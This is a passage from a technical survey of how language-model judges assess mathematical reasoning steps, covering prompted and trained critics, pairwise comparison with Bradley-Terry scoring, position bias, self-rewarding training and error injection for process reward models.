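| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | PRM | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | PRM | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Prompted critic | 32.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Prompted critic | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted critic | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Prompted critic | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | Prompted critic | 87.9 |

GPT-4o beat Skywork-PRM-7B, the best of the existing PRMs tested, by almost 20 points without any training for the task. The PRMs' scores also fell more on harder problems. Skywork-PRM-7B scored 70.8 on the grade-school problems and 21.0 on Omni-MATH, while o1-mini scored 93.2 and 82.4.

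The comparison favoured the critics because the strong ones were mostly much larger than the PRMs, and the open models among them used a majority vote over eight critiques. QwQ-32B-Preview averaged only about 49 with a single critique.

At equal size, however, the trained PRM beats the prompted critic. Zheng and colleagues trained the best PRM in the table from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, using the human labels in PRM800K. It scored 56.5, while the same starting model prompted as a critic scored 19.9. Later PRMs improved further, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, at 73.5, is ahead of every prompted critic in the table except o1-mini. So the 2024 results support prompting a strong model as a critic, but they don't show that a critique beats a trained score when both come from a small model.

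Two small models made opposite mistakes as critics. On the competition problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct accepted fewer than 3 percent of the correct solutions, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct accepted 98 percent of them but located only 3 percent of the errors. Both models received the same prompt, so asking for a critique doesn't by itself make a judge reliable.

The two strongest critics, QwQ-32B-Preview and o1-mini, are reasoning models, trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. Later tests of smaller open models showed the same advantage. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) gave the ProcessBench prompt to two models with 14 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 49.7, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, scored 68.8. A designer can get this improvement by choosing a reasoning model, without any critic training.

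### What training adds

In 2025, several teams trained critics to write more deliberate critiques. The results below are again averages over the four ProcessBench sets.

| Study | Starting model | Prompted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues (DeepCritic) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 32.7 | 66.3 |
| Tang and colleagues (RefCritic) | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 49.7 | 68.0 |
| Tang and colleagues (RefCritic) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 68.8 | 77.1 |

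Small score differences between the studies mean little, because DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which neither team trained, scored 67.5 as a prompted critic in the RefCritic study and about 61 in the DeepCritic study.

DeepCritic was trained on critiques that include a second look at each step. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct first wrote a critique of the step, then a critique of that critique, which had to check the step by another method or look for flaws in the first critique. In the coat example, the first critique might confirm that 10 percent of $50 is $5. The second could start from the price the customer pays and find that the tax should be $4. Qwen then merged the two into one text that reads as if the critic had reconsidered.

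Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model on about 4,500 of these merged critiques, which raised its ProcessBench average from about 33 to 52. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model whenever it correctly identified the first error. This raised the average to 66 with 40,700 human-labelled examples from PRM800K, and to about 62 with 14,200 examples labelled by Monte Carlo estimation.

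In the training examples that Yang and colleagues kept, the second critique had corrected the first verdict on about 14 percent of wrong steps and 3 percent of correct ones. These figures don't show that every judge would improve if the prompt told it to review its own critique. Yang and colleagues sampled 16 second critiques for each step and chose one that agreed with the human label, which someone without labels can't do. They also discarded any solution for which they couldn't do this at every step.

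RefCritic's training rewards critiques that help the solver. The critic gets 1 point for correctly judging whether the whole solution is right. If it correctly rejects a wrong solution, the solver uses the critique to write eight revisions, and the critic also gets the fraction of them that reach the right answer. Suppose the critic rejects the coat solution with the comment "check the tax", and two of the eight revisions end at $44. Its reward is 1 + 2/8 = 1.25. If it instead explains that the tax applies to the sale price, and seven revisions succeed, its reward is 1 + 7/8 = 1.875.

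The reward for revisions takes a lot of computation, so Tang and colleagues added it only after 600 rounds of training on verdicts alone. With the resulting critic, built on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one revision raised the solver's accuracy on the 2025 AIME competition from 14.4 percent to 21.2 percent. A critic trained for the same extra rounds on verdicts alone raised it to 19.6 percent. So most of the improvement came from learning to give better verdicts, and the reward for revisions added a little more.

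The RefCritic training used no step labels, yet the critics became much better at locating errors. Their average critique also grew, from about 500 to 3,500 tokens for the Qwen-based critic and from 3,000 to 8,000 for the critic built on a reasoning model. Length and accuracy rose together during training, but this doesn't show that a longer critique from an untrained judge would be more accurate.

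STEPWISER trains the judge on single steps. Xiong and colleagues labeled each step by sampling 16 continuations after it and comparing their success rate with the rate before the step. Suppose 12 of 16 continuations from step 2 of the coat solution reach $44, but only 2 of 16 do so from step 3, so the success rate falls to about 17 percent of its earlier value. In one version, a 7B judge learns to reject any step that leaves the rate at 70 percent or less of its earlier value, so step 3 counts as wrong. An ordinary hard label would have marked it correct because some continuations succeeded. Judges trained on labels from this comparison scored 60.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 53.8 for those trained on hard labels.

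The team also had to balance the training data so that half the steps were good and half bad. Without that balance, the judge learned to approve most steps, and its score dropped from 60.5 to 47.9.

Xiong and colleagues then used the judge to guide a solver. After each step, the judge either accepted it or made the solver write a replacement, with up to five attempts. The 7B solver's accuracy on 500 competition problems rose from 73.3 to 79.0 percent. A judge trained on the same labels to give only a verdict raised accuracy to 76.7 percent. That judge learned by imitation, without reinforcement learning, so the 2.3-point difference doesn't measure the value of the written critique alone.

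All of these gains came from training rather than prompting. Even so, the trained critics in the table scored below o1-mini, which had reached 87.9 in 2024 with only a prompt. Someone with access to a strong reasoning model would therefore need a reason other than peak accuracy to train a small critic, such as lower running costs.

### The right step for the wrong reason

A critic can identify the step that contains the mistake and still misunderstand the mistake. Suppose it rejects step 3 of the coat solution because "shops don't charge tax on clothing". ProcessBench would count this as correct because the step index is right, but a solver that followed the critique would get $40, which is wrong.

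Tang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 10,000 critiques before any reinforcement learning. Its accuracy at judging AIME solutions rose from 51.8 to 80.6 percent, but the solver's accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5 to 15.0 percent. They found that the critic often reached correct verdicts through flawed or superficial reasoning and gave vague advice.

The solver was right only 14.4 percent of the time. If the test kept the same mix of right and wrong solutions, a critic that rejected all of them would have scored about 86 percent, more than the actual critic's 80.6 percent. Much of the apparent progress could have come from rejecting more often.

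Even the opening example in the DeepCritic paper has this flaw. The problem asks for the smallest perfect square that is the sum of four consecutive positive even integers. The solution lets x be the smallest integer and y² the sum, so 4x + 12 = y². It then states that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4, which Yang and colleagues mark as the error. An untrained critic repeats the claim and approves it. The trained critic works through the algebra and rejects the claim, arguing that y only has to be even.

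But the claim is true. If y = 2k, then x = k² − 3. Since x is even, k must be odd, so y − 2 = 2(k − 1) and y + 2 = 2(k + 1) are both multiples of 4. The trained critic did not account for x being even. The solution states its claim without proof, which would be a fair reason to reject the step, but the critic gave a different reason.

To catch such cases, the SCRIT study by Tang and colleagues requires the critic to identify the wrong step and give a valid correction. In the coat example, the critic would have to name step 3 and then finish the solution correctly, reaching $44. Under this rule, the average ProcessBench scores were about 65 for o1-mini and 41 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared with 87.9 and 61.2 under the ordinary rule.

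The drop in score overstates how often critics are right for the wrong reason, because a critic may understand a mistake and still be unable to solve the problem. With o1-mini, the score fell by about 5 points on grade-school problems and by 44 on Omni-MATH, where finishing the solution is much harder. The grade-school figure is probably closer to the true rate, at least on easy problems.

A correct revision doesn't prove that the critique was good either. Yang and colleagues prompted DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to stop at the first error, but it often continued and gave the right answer. The solver could then copy that answer without using any information about its mistake. The RefCritic prompt therefore includes an instruction not to reveal the answer.

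Tang and colleagues also used corrections to filter SCRIT's training data. They gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct a correct reference solution, had it critique and correct another solution, and kept the critique only if the model then judged the correction to be valid. About half of 665,000 solutions passed. The filter removed critiques that approved every intermediate step and then rejected the final answer. Such a critique reaches the right verdict on the whole solution but does not locate the first error. Fine-tuning on a balanced set of 170,000 examples raised the model's ProcessBench average under the stricter rule from 41 to 50, and the trained critic no longer needed the reference solution.

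If the judge only supplies labels for a PRM, a correct step index is enough, even if the critique gives a bad reason for it. But if a solver or an auditor will read the critique, its text needs checking too, ideally on problems where the correct diagnosis is already known.

### Checking every part can miss what isn't there

Critics do better when they examine a solution in detail. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether splitting a judgement into smaller parts also helps, using answers to factual questions. The judge saw a reference answer and a candidate answer and decided whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partly or not at all. An answer that left out part of the reference counted as only partly supported.

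One design had the judge list the candidate's claims and check each against the reference, while another had it assess the whole answer with a rubric. On ASQA, a set of questions with several valid answers, the rubric was more accurate for all four judge models, by 7 to 16 points. The incomplete answers in ASQA contained only half of what the reference did. When GPT-4.1 listed the candidate's claims, it recognised 16 percent of these answers as incomplete, because every claim it listed was correct.

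When GPT-4.1 instead listed the claims in the reference and looked for each one in the candidate, it recognised 87 percent. On TruthfulQA, where the bad answers were common misconceptions, listing the candidate's claims worked at least as well as the rubric for every model. Zhang concludes that the parts a judge checks should match what the label measures. The result also depends on how strict the label is. On 60 examples that Zhang labelled by hand with a looser standard for completeness, listing the candidate's claims worked better than the rubric.

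The study didn't test reasoning steps, but a critic that goes through a proof step by step could miss omissions in the same way. Take a proof that n² + n is even for every whole number n:

1. Suppose n is even.
2. Then n² and n are both even, so their sum is even.
3. Therefore n² + n is even for every n.

The first two steps are correct, and the statement in step 3 is true, but the proof is incomplete because it never deals with odd numbers. A critic that checks only whether each statement is true will pass all three steps. To find the gap, it has to check at step 3 whether the earlier steps have dealt with every case the conclusion covers.

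## Comparing two candidate steps

A judge that rates or critiques one step has nothing to set it against. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees the problem, the steps so far and two candidates for the next step, and chooses the better one. After step 2 of the coat solution, which finds the sale price of $40, the candidates might be:

> A. The tax is 10 percent of $40, or $4.
>
> B. The tax is 10 percent of $50, or $5.

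The judge should choose A. The two steps differ only in the price to which they apply the tax, so comparing them gives even a judge that tends to check just the arithmetic a reason to check which price is right.

Now suppose the solver never wrote A, and the judge has to compare B with another wrong step:

> C. The tax is 10 percent of the $10 discount, or $1.

Steps B and C are both wrong. B leads to a total of $45 and C to $41, while the right answer is $44. A judge might still choose B because $45 is closer or because taxing the original price is a more natural mistake. Letting the judge declare a tie doesn't solve this, because a tie could mean that both steps are right or that both are wrong. The designer can add the option "both are wrong", but the judge then has to decide whether each step is correct, as in a direct rating.

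### Turning wins into scores

With three or more candidates, the judge compares them in pairs, and the simplest score for each candidate is its number of wins. If A beats B and C, and B beats C, the scores are 2, 1 and 0. These scores give the order of the candidates but not how much better one is than another.

Repeating each comparison gives more detail. Suppose the judge compares each pair ten times. A beats B eight times, B beats C eight times, and A beats C nine times, so the totals are 17, 10 and 3. The Bradley-Terry model, the standard way to turn such results into scores, uses the same formula as PRMs that learn from comparisons:

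P(i beats j) = σ(s_i − s_j),

where s_i is the score of candidate i. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed results most probable. Here they are 1.25 for A, 0 for B and −1.25 for C. They imply that A beats B 78 percent of the time, B beats C 78 percent of the time, and A beats C 92 percent of the time, close to the observed 80, 80 and 90. As with those PRMs, only the differences between scores matter, so A's 1.25 doesn't show that A is correct.

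Counting wins and fitting a Bradley-Terry model put the candidates in the same order. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) proves that this always happens when the win probability of every pair is known. A designer who compares every pair equally often and only needs the best and worst steps can therefore count wins. Bradley-Terry is more useful when some comparisons are missing, because it accounts for the strength of each candidate's opponents.

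The model has no finite best score for a candidate that never loses, because a higher score always fits its results slightly better. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, fitted the model to the judge's probabilities instead of wins and losses, so a candidate preferred with a probability of 0.9 counts as 0.9 of a win and 0.1 of a loss. This gave more accurate estimates.

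### When preferences form a cycle

A judge may prefer one step to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Consider three correct ways to continue after step 2:

> D. The tax is $4.
>
> E. The tax is 10 percent of $40, or $4.
>
> F. The total is $44.

The judge might prefer step E to step D because E shows its working, F to E because F finishes the problem, and D to F because D makes a smaller leap. Each choice is reasonable, but each step wins once and loses once, so their Bradley-Terry scores are equal.

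When pairwise comparisons form a cycle, another rule has to choose between the candidates. *LLaMA-Berry* (2024), which ranks whole solutions, first adds implied wins, so if D beats F and F beats E, D also counts as beating E. Every solution in a cycle therefore counts as beating every other. The method breaks these ties with the logits of its comparison model, which show how strongly the model favoured each winner.

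Xu and colleagues measured how often such contradictions occur when a judge compares three models' answers to general instructions. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the rate was about 4 percent when the three models clearly differed in quality and 8 percent when they were similar. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was 21 to 23 percent in every case. For GPT-4-Turbo, the 8 percent figure is probably the better guide to comparing single steps, because candidate steps often come from the same model and differ little, but the study didn't test steps.

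Changing the prompt didn't solve the problem. Adding a checklist reduced contradictions slightly, but asking the judge to reason first and letting it declare ties each increased them.

### A model trained on its own comparisons

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method based on pairwise comparisons of steps. In earlier self-rewarding work, a model wrote several answers, scored them and trained on the ones it preferred. This made the model better at following instructions but worked poorly for mathematics, where performance could fall. Zhang and colleagues argued that a score for a whole solution is too coarse and that it's hard to define what each score should mean.

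They trained two base models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-72B, to solve problems in numbered steps and to compare steps. The training data contained 28,889 solutions and about 4,200 comparisons with written explanations.

The team produced the comparisons by training a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and using it to find the best and worst candidate steps at each point in a search. OpenAI's o1 then compared each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. The team kept a pair only if o1 gave the same verdict both times and agreed with the PRM. Later rounds of training used only the model's own judgements, but the model had first learned to judge from human labels and o1, a stronger model.

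The judge is prompted to compare the two candidate steps on correctness and helpfulness and to ignore their order and length. It must explain its choice before naming the winner, so each comparison includes a written critique.

The model then solves new problems as follows:

1. It writes six candidates for the next step.
2. It compares them in pairs and counts each candidate's wins.
3. It adds the candidate with the most wins to the solution and stores the best and worst candidates as a training pair.
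4. If all six candidates have the same number of wins, it discards the previous step and its training pair, and tries again from there.

Six candidates form 15 pairs, and 15 wins can't be divided equally among six candidates. All six can therefore tie only if the judge compares each pair in both orders or if some comparisons have no winner.

The model next trains on the stored pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each pair, the training reduces the loss

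−ln σ(β ln(p_best / r_best) − β ln(p_worst / r_worst)),

where p is the probability that the model gives to a step, r is the probability that a fixed reference copy gives to it, and β controls how far the model may drift from that copy. When the two models are identical, both ratios are 1 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the best step and halves that of the worst, the loss falls to 0.626.

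The "best" step may still be wrong, because the training favours whichever candidate won.

Zhang and colleagues ran three rounds, using 400, 800 and 1,200 problems. They also trained models with the older method, which scores whole solutions. The table gives the average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

| Stage | 7B, comparing steps | 7B, scoring solutions | 72B, comparing steps | 72B, scoring solutions |
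|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 36.1 | 36.1 | 48.6 | 48.6 |
| Initial fine-tuning | 51.3 | 51.9 | 55.9 | 57.1 |
| Round 1 | 53.8 | 50.2 | 59.4 | 58.7 |
| Round 2 | 54.2 | 51.1 | 59.3 | 58.5 |
| Round 3 | 55.7 | 53.1 | 60.6 | 55.8 |

Comparing steps gave the better final result at both model sizes, but most of the total improvement came from the initial fine-tuning. The three rounds of self-training added 4.4 points to the 7B model and 4.7 to the 72B model.

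Even these gains depend heavily on two small tests, AIME 2024 with 30 problems and AMC 2023 with 40. After self-training, the 72B model solved three more problems on AIME and five more on AMC, which accounts for about four fifths of the rise in its average. On the other four benchmarks, the 72B model gained an average of 1.3 points and the 7B model gained about 2.5.

The team also tested the models as judges on 500 comparisons. The 72B model chose the expected step 73 percent of the time before any training, 96 percent after the initial fine-tuning, and 96 percent after the last round of self-training. The 7B model scored 57, 93 and 92 percent at the same three stages. Self-training therefore didn't noticeably improve the judging. The high scores partly reflect an easy test, because each pair contained a best and a worst candidate, and the team had already removed every pair on which o1 and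 the PRM disagreed.

The comparisons can also guide the finished model as it solves a problem. When the 72B model wrote six candidates for each step and kept the one that won the comparisons, its average score rose from 60.6 to 62.4.

### Is comparing more accurate than scoring?

The main evidence for comparing steps instead of scoring them comes from an appendix to the same paper. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and measured its consistency and its agreement with humans. Consistency was 0.84 for comparing steps and 0.72 for scoring them. Agreement was 0.88 for comparing and 0.32 for scoring.

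The gap in agreement doesn't by itself show that comparison works better than scoring, because GPT-4o compared single steps but scored whole solutions. A long solution gives the judge more chances to miss something, so scoring could have done worse even if the type of question made no difference.

The appendix also doesn't define either measure or give the number of examples. If agreement means giving exactly the same verdict as a human, a judge that guesses at random would agree half the time when choosing between two steps and a fifth of the time on a five-point scale, so the two figures have different baselines.

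A fair test would have the same judge score and compare the same steps. Yu (2026) ran such a test in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, using parts of agent runs instead of mathematical steps. The agent had to land a simulated spacecraft on a pad. Two judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash, read descriptions of what the craft did from a given moment onwards, scored each description from 0 to 10, and compared descriptions in pairs.

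When comparing two runs directly, Flash-Lite picked the one with the higher simulator reward 65 percent of the time, and Flash 66 percent. Ranking the runs by the judges' scores gave 57 and 55 percent, counting a tie as half right. This is better evidence for comparing than the GPT-4o figures, because both methods used the same judges and texts.

Part of the gap comes from the coarse scale, which gave about half of the pairs tied scores. Among the remaining pairs, the scores gave the right order for about 63 percent with Flash-Lite and 61 percent with Flash. Those pairs were probably easier than average, so comparing steps directly may still have an advantage. But a finer score, such as an average weighted by token probabilities, would produce fewer ties and might narrow the gap.

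When two runs were almost equally good, neither comparing nor scoring did much better than chance. This mattered when Yu added a requirement to land on the left half of the pad and trained the craft with Flash-Lite's rankings as the only reward. In a check beforehand, Flash-Lite had preferred the left landing in 98 percent of pairs, but in the first training attempt the craft crashed in every episode. Early in training, nearly every comparison was between two crashes, and the descriptions left out the speeds that would have shown which was worse.

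With fuller descriptions, the craft learned to finish on the left but landed in only 27 percent of episodes, against 92 percent when the comparisons came from the true objective. A judge could have the same difficulty with a weak solver of mathematics problems, since many of the solver's candidate steps will be wrong in similar ways.

### The order of the candidates

A judge's choice can depend on which candidate comes first. Suppose it picks A, the correct tax step, when A comes first, but picks B when B comes first. The steps haven't changed, so the judge is responding at least partly to their position.

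A judge's verdict often changes when the two answers are swapped. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three small models on 1,120 pairs of answers, in both orders. The verdict changed for 76 percent of pairs with Llama3-8B-Instruct, 44 percent with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 25 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares answers containing advertising, it changed for an average of 31 percent of pairs across eight judges.

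The direction of the bias varies too. In *BayesJudge* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly favoured the second candidate when order affected its verdict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the same model favoured the first on 21 of 29 questions. A designer therefore has to measure a model's bias with the actual prompt and material, rather than correct for it using a published figure.

A judge can also be inconsistent without favouring either position overall. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 compare pairs of explanations, each written as a numbered list of reasoning steps. The model chose the first explanation 50.8 percent of the time, so it had almost no overall preference for either position, but its verdict changed on 15 percent of pairs when the order changed.

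The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order the second time, which doubles the number of calls. The designer can discard pairs with conflicting verdicts, as Zhang and colleagues did with o1's verdicts, or average the judge's probabilities. If the judge prefers A with probability 0.9 when A comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, the average is 0.75, so A wins. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the steps tie.

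Averaging a judge's preferences over both orders of the two steps helps more when the judge is good. Xu and colleagues found that averaging produced 17 to 44 percent fewer contradictory preferences than asking once in a random order with GPT-4-Turbo, but slightly more with GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices depended so heavily on position that averaging left many probabilities close to 0.5, where small differences can easily form a cycle.

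Asking the judge once, with the candidates in random order, may be enough for training, because order bias then favours each candidate equally often and averages out over many comparisons. Yu simulated a judge whose order bias reversed about a quarter of the labels. The spacecraft's average reward fell only from 262 to 250, while random errors at the same rate cut it to 70. A search that chooses a step from one comparison doesn't benefit from this averaging.

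*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) uses the judge's internal activations to predict whether swapping the two steps would change the verdict. A designer could then repeat only the doubtful comparisons, but this requires access to the model's internals.

Swapping the two steps removes only the effect of their order. A judge that mistakenly applies sales tax to the original price will choose B in both orders and appear consistent.

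### An agreement figure that doesn't add up

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) present evidence against pairwise comparison in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, a study of software-engineering tasks. For each of three tasks, they formed 150 pairs of responses and showed each pair to the judges in both orders. The judge could choose either response or declare a tie. Two people's scores for the responses determined the right verdict.

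BatchEval and G-Eval, both using GPT-4o, were the most accurate methods on translating code between programming languages, each at 65 percent. But when the order of the two responses was swapped, they reportedly gave the same verdict only 21 and 17 percent of the time, respectively. Wang and colleagues concluded that comparisons were unreliable and advised developers to score responses individually.

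These figures can't both be right if agreement means that the same response won both times. G-Eval's 17.33 percent agreement is 26 of the 150 pairs. Even if G-Eval was right both times on all 26, it could be right at most once on each of the other 124, because the correct verdict doesn't change with the order. It could therefore give at most 52 + 124 = 176 correct verdicts out of 300, or 58.67 percent, but its reported accuracy was 64.67 percent. BatchEval's figures are inconsistent in the same way.

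One possible explanation is that the agreement figure counts how often the judge gave the same position label, such as "first", before and after the swap. A judge that keeps choosing the same response has to change its label, so a low figure would be a good sign. This would also explain why Llama-2-13B-Chat had the highest agreement, at 79 percent, with an accuracy of 36 percent. A weak judge that nearly always answers "first" would have high agreement by this measure.

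If this explanation is correct, the most accurate judges were also among the most consistent. The study's other figures don't show whether scoring works better than comparing, because the study measured scoring by correlation with human scores and comparing by the share of correct verdicts.

### Longer and fewer steps

Training on comparisons can also change how the solver writes. Between initial fine-tuning and the last round, the 72B self-rewarding model's average number of steps on the MATH benchmark fell from 8.4 to 5.5, while the average length of a step rose by 58 percent. Multiplying the two averages suggests that whole solutions grew by only about 4 percent, so the model seems to have merged steps instead of padding them.

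Zhang and colleagues interpret the longer steps as higher in quality and link the change to the judge's preferences. The prompt told the judge to ignore length, but it also asked for helpfulness, and a longer step can do more of the work. Consider two correct candidates after step 2:

> G. The tax is 10 percent of $40, or $4.
>
> H. The tax is 10 percent of $40, or $4, so the total is $44.

H finishes the problem, so a judge could reasonably call it more helpful. If such steps keep winning, the solver learns to combine two steps into one. The next judge has more to check in each step, and more of the steps may be only partly correct.

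The judge may also favour longer text. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), the longer of two whole responses won 53.7 percent of about 149,000 comparisons. Even a preference this mild could build up in the self-rewarding method, which picks the best of six candidates at every step and trains on the results for three rounds.

A designer can separate length from quality by estimating how often each kind of step wins when both candidates are equally long. *Reasoning Consensus* does this for lists of steps by fitting a model of the judge's choices that includes the ratio of the two lists' lengths. The most direct check for the self-rewarding method would be to compare pairs like G and H, where both steps are correct and one goes further, with pairs where the longer step only adds words.

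## Injecting an error into a correct solution

In error injection, a model takes a correct solution and writes a mistake into it, so the designer knows which step is wrong before any judge reads it. With a rating, a critique or a comparison, the judge sees a step of unknown quality and its verdict becomes the label.

The case for injection is that making a mistake is easier than finding one. In the coat problem, a judge has to work out which price the tax applies to, but a model can write the wrong step by changing $40 to $50. Each label requires generating little more than one new step, and the designer decides where the error goes and what kind it is. The method also produces matched pairs of right and wrong steps that follow the same earlier steps, so a PRM can't tell them apart by the topic or difficulty of the problem.

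The simplest injections don't need a language model. *Deductive Beam Search* (2024) made wrong steps by changing a number on the left side of an equation, substituting a later step from the same solution, or inserting a step from elsewhere in the dataset. It then trained a verifier to score the correct step above all three kinds of wrong step. In the coat example, changing a number might give "10 percent of $50 is $4". Anyone can reject that by redoing the calculation, but a language model can write subtler mistakes.

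### The procedure on the coat problem

The starting point is a correct solution:

1. The discount is $10.
2. The price is $40.
3. The tax is 10 percent of $40, or $4.
4. The total is $44.

The designer then works through five stages:

1. **Verify the solution.** Every step has to be right, as well as the final answer.
2. **Choose a step and an error type.** Here the choice is step 3 and a misreading of the question.
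3. **Rewrite the step.** The model writes "The tax is 10 percent of $50, or $5."
4. **Recompute or cut what follows.** If step 4 still gives $44, a judge can see that something is wrong without knowing anything about tax, because 40 plus 5 is not 44. The designer can change the total to $45 or delete everything after step 3.
5. **Check that the new step is wrong.**

Steps 1 and 2 get the label "correct" and step 3 gets the label "wrong". If the designer keeps a recomputed step 4, its label depends on the rule for carried-forward errors. Ending the solution at step 3 is simpler and is enough for training a process reward model (PRM) on first errors. Recomputing step 4 gives a complete solution, which is useful for testing whether a judge can find the first error when later steps are also affected.

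### When the label is wrong

The new step may still be correct. Suppose the model rewrites step 3 as "The tax is 10 percent of 80 percent of $50, or $4." This only looks different from the original, and a PRM trained on it as an error learns to reject a correct step. GPT-4o made most of the 6,216 cases in *PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) by altering correct solutions. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and found just over 92 percent of the changes correct and reasonable. If the sample was representative, nearly 500 cases in the benchmark may be faulty.

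The original may also contain a mistake already. Consider this solution:

1. The tax is 10 percent of $50, or $5.
2. The price with tax is $55.
3. The discount is 20 percent of $55, or $11.
4. The total is $44.

Step 1 taxes the full price, although the question says the discount comes first. The final answer is right only because the order of the two percentages doesn't affect the total. If the designer checks only the final answer and the model then injects an error into step 3, the label will give step 3 as the first error instead of step 1.

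*VersaPRM* took its starting solutions from a set that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had labelled as fully correct. A manual check of 30 such solutions confirmed 83 percent of the labels, so about one in six solutions may already have contained an error. An existing error that comes after the injected one does no harm if the designer cuts the solution at the injected one, so the share of spoiled labels is probably lower.

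A designer can test each altered step by sampling continuations from it. In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept a pair of steps only if a solver reached the right answer in at least 75 percent of continuations from the original step and in none of those from the altered step. Harmless changes rarely pass this test. If a solver succeeds 75 percent of the time from either version, the chance that four continuations from the altered step all fail is 0.25⁴, or about 0.4 percent.

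The same test discards many real errors. In the earlier Monte Carlo example, one of eight continuations corrected the $5 tax, so the test would discard the coat error. It keeps only mistakes that the particular solver didn't recover from. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) finds that the errors in Monte Carlo labels depend on the model that writes the continuations, so the test would probably keep a different set of mistakes with a different solver.

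### Asking a model for an error

*VersaPRM* tried the most direct form of injection, on multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, including law, history and physics. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read a whole solution, picked a step where the reasoning could plausibly go wrong, and rewrote it in the same style. It also had to explain the flaw. Each prompt offered only two of five error types, chosen at random, so that the model would produce a variety of mistakes. For step 3 of the coat solution, the five types might give:

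| Error type | Altered step |
|---|---|
| Conflict with an earlier step | "The price is $45, so the tax is $4.50." |
| Irrelevant information | "The shop closes at six." |
| False fact | "Ten percent is one fifth, so the tax is $8." |
| False assumption | "Clothing is exempt, so the tax is $0." |
| Misreading of the question | "The tax is 10 percent of the original $50, or $5." |

The model produced 73,829 altered steps, about two for each solution labelled as fully correct. Adding them to the training data did not significantly improve the PRM. The paper does claim a gain in fields far from mathematics for majority voting weighted by the PRM's scores, but not for best-of-N.

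The training set already contained 47,163 solutions with natural errors, so the injected ones may have added little. Another possible reason is that the 70B model wrote the altered steps, while a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote the rest. A PRM could have learned to recognise the larger model's style instead of the mistakes. The researchers didn't test either explanation and leave open whether a more sophisticated form of injection would help.

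### Recomputing the rest with a prover

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, avoid most of these problems by building each correct solution with a symbolic prover, a program that derives conclusions from facts and logical rules. They therefore know that every step follows from the earlier ones.

Suppose Rex is a dog, all dogs are mammals, all mammals are warm-blooded and all reptiles are cold-blooded. The correct solution concludes that Rex is a mammal and is therefore warm-blooded. The method might change the first conclusion to "Rex is a reptile". The prover then continues from this false statement and concludes that Rex is cold-blooded, so the later steps are consistent with the error.

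The prover also checks the altered step. If "Rex is a reptile" followed from the original facts, the method would reject the sample. It would also reject "Rex is an animal" if the facts also said that all mammals are animals. This check can't catch errors such as using a rule backwards, because the conclusion may still be true. The method tests for those errors by checking the structure of the reasoning.

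Finally, Chi and Wang translate the correct and the altered solution into ordinary language, using the same names and background in both. The two versions then differ mainly in their reasoning, so a PRM has fewer stylistic clues.

The resulting PRMs were tested on picking the best of eight solutions on seven logic benchmarks. With solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, the average score rose from 0.528 when the base model picked to 0.591 when the new PRM did. With Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 0.567 to 0.615. The best alternative PRMs scored only slightly less, at 0.575 and 0.610, and the new PRMs were about ten points behind on the tracking benchmark.

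The method depends on error templates and on problems with a clear logical form. Chi and Wang acknowledge that the templates may not cover the mistakes models make in open-ended reasoning.

### Training a generator to fool the PRM

A fixed set of injected errors doesn't get harder as the PRM improves. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, therefore trained the model that writes the errors, the generator, alongside the PRM. Both started from Llama-3.1-8B. The generator rewrote steps from the reference solutions to competition problems, and the PRM judged the results. The rewards were:

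| Rewritten step | PRM's verdict | Generator's reward | PRM's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | +1 |
| Correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Correct | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

The generator gets a positive reward only when it writes a real error that the PRM misses. Suppose 10 percent of its rewrites are harmless and the PRM misses 30 percent of the others. Its average reward is 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.17. If the PRM improves and misses only 10 percent of the real errors, the average falls to −0.01, so the generator has to find new kinds of error.

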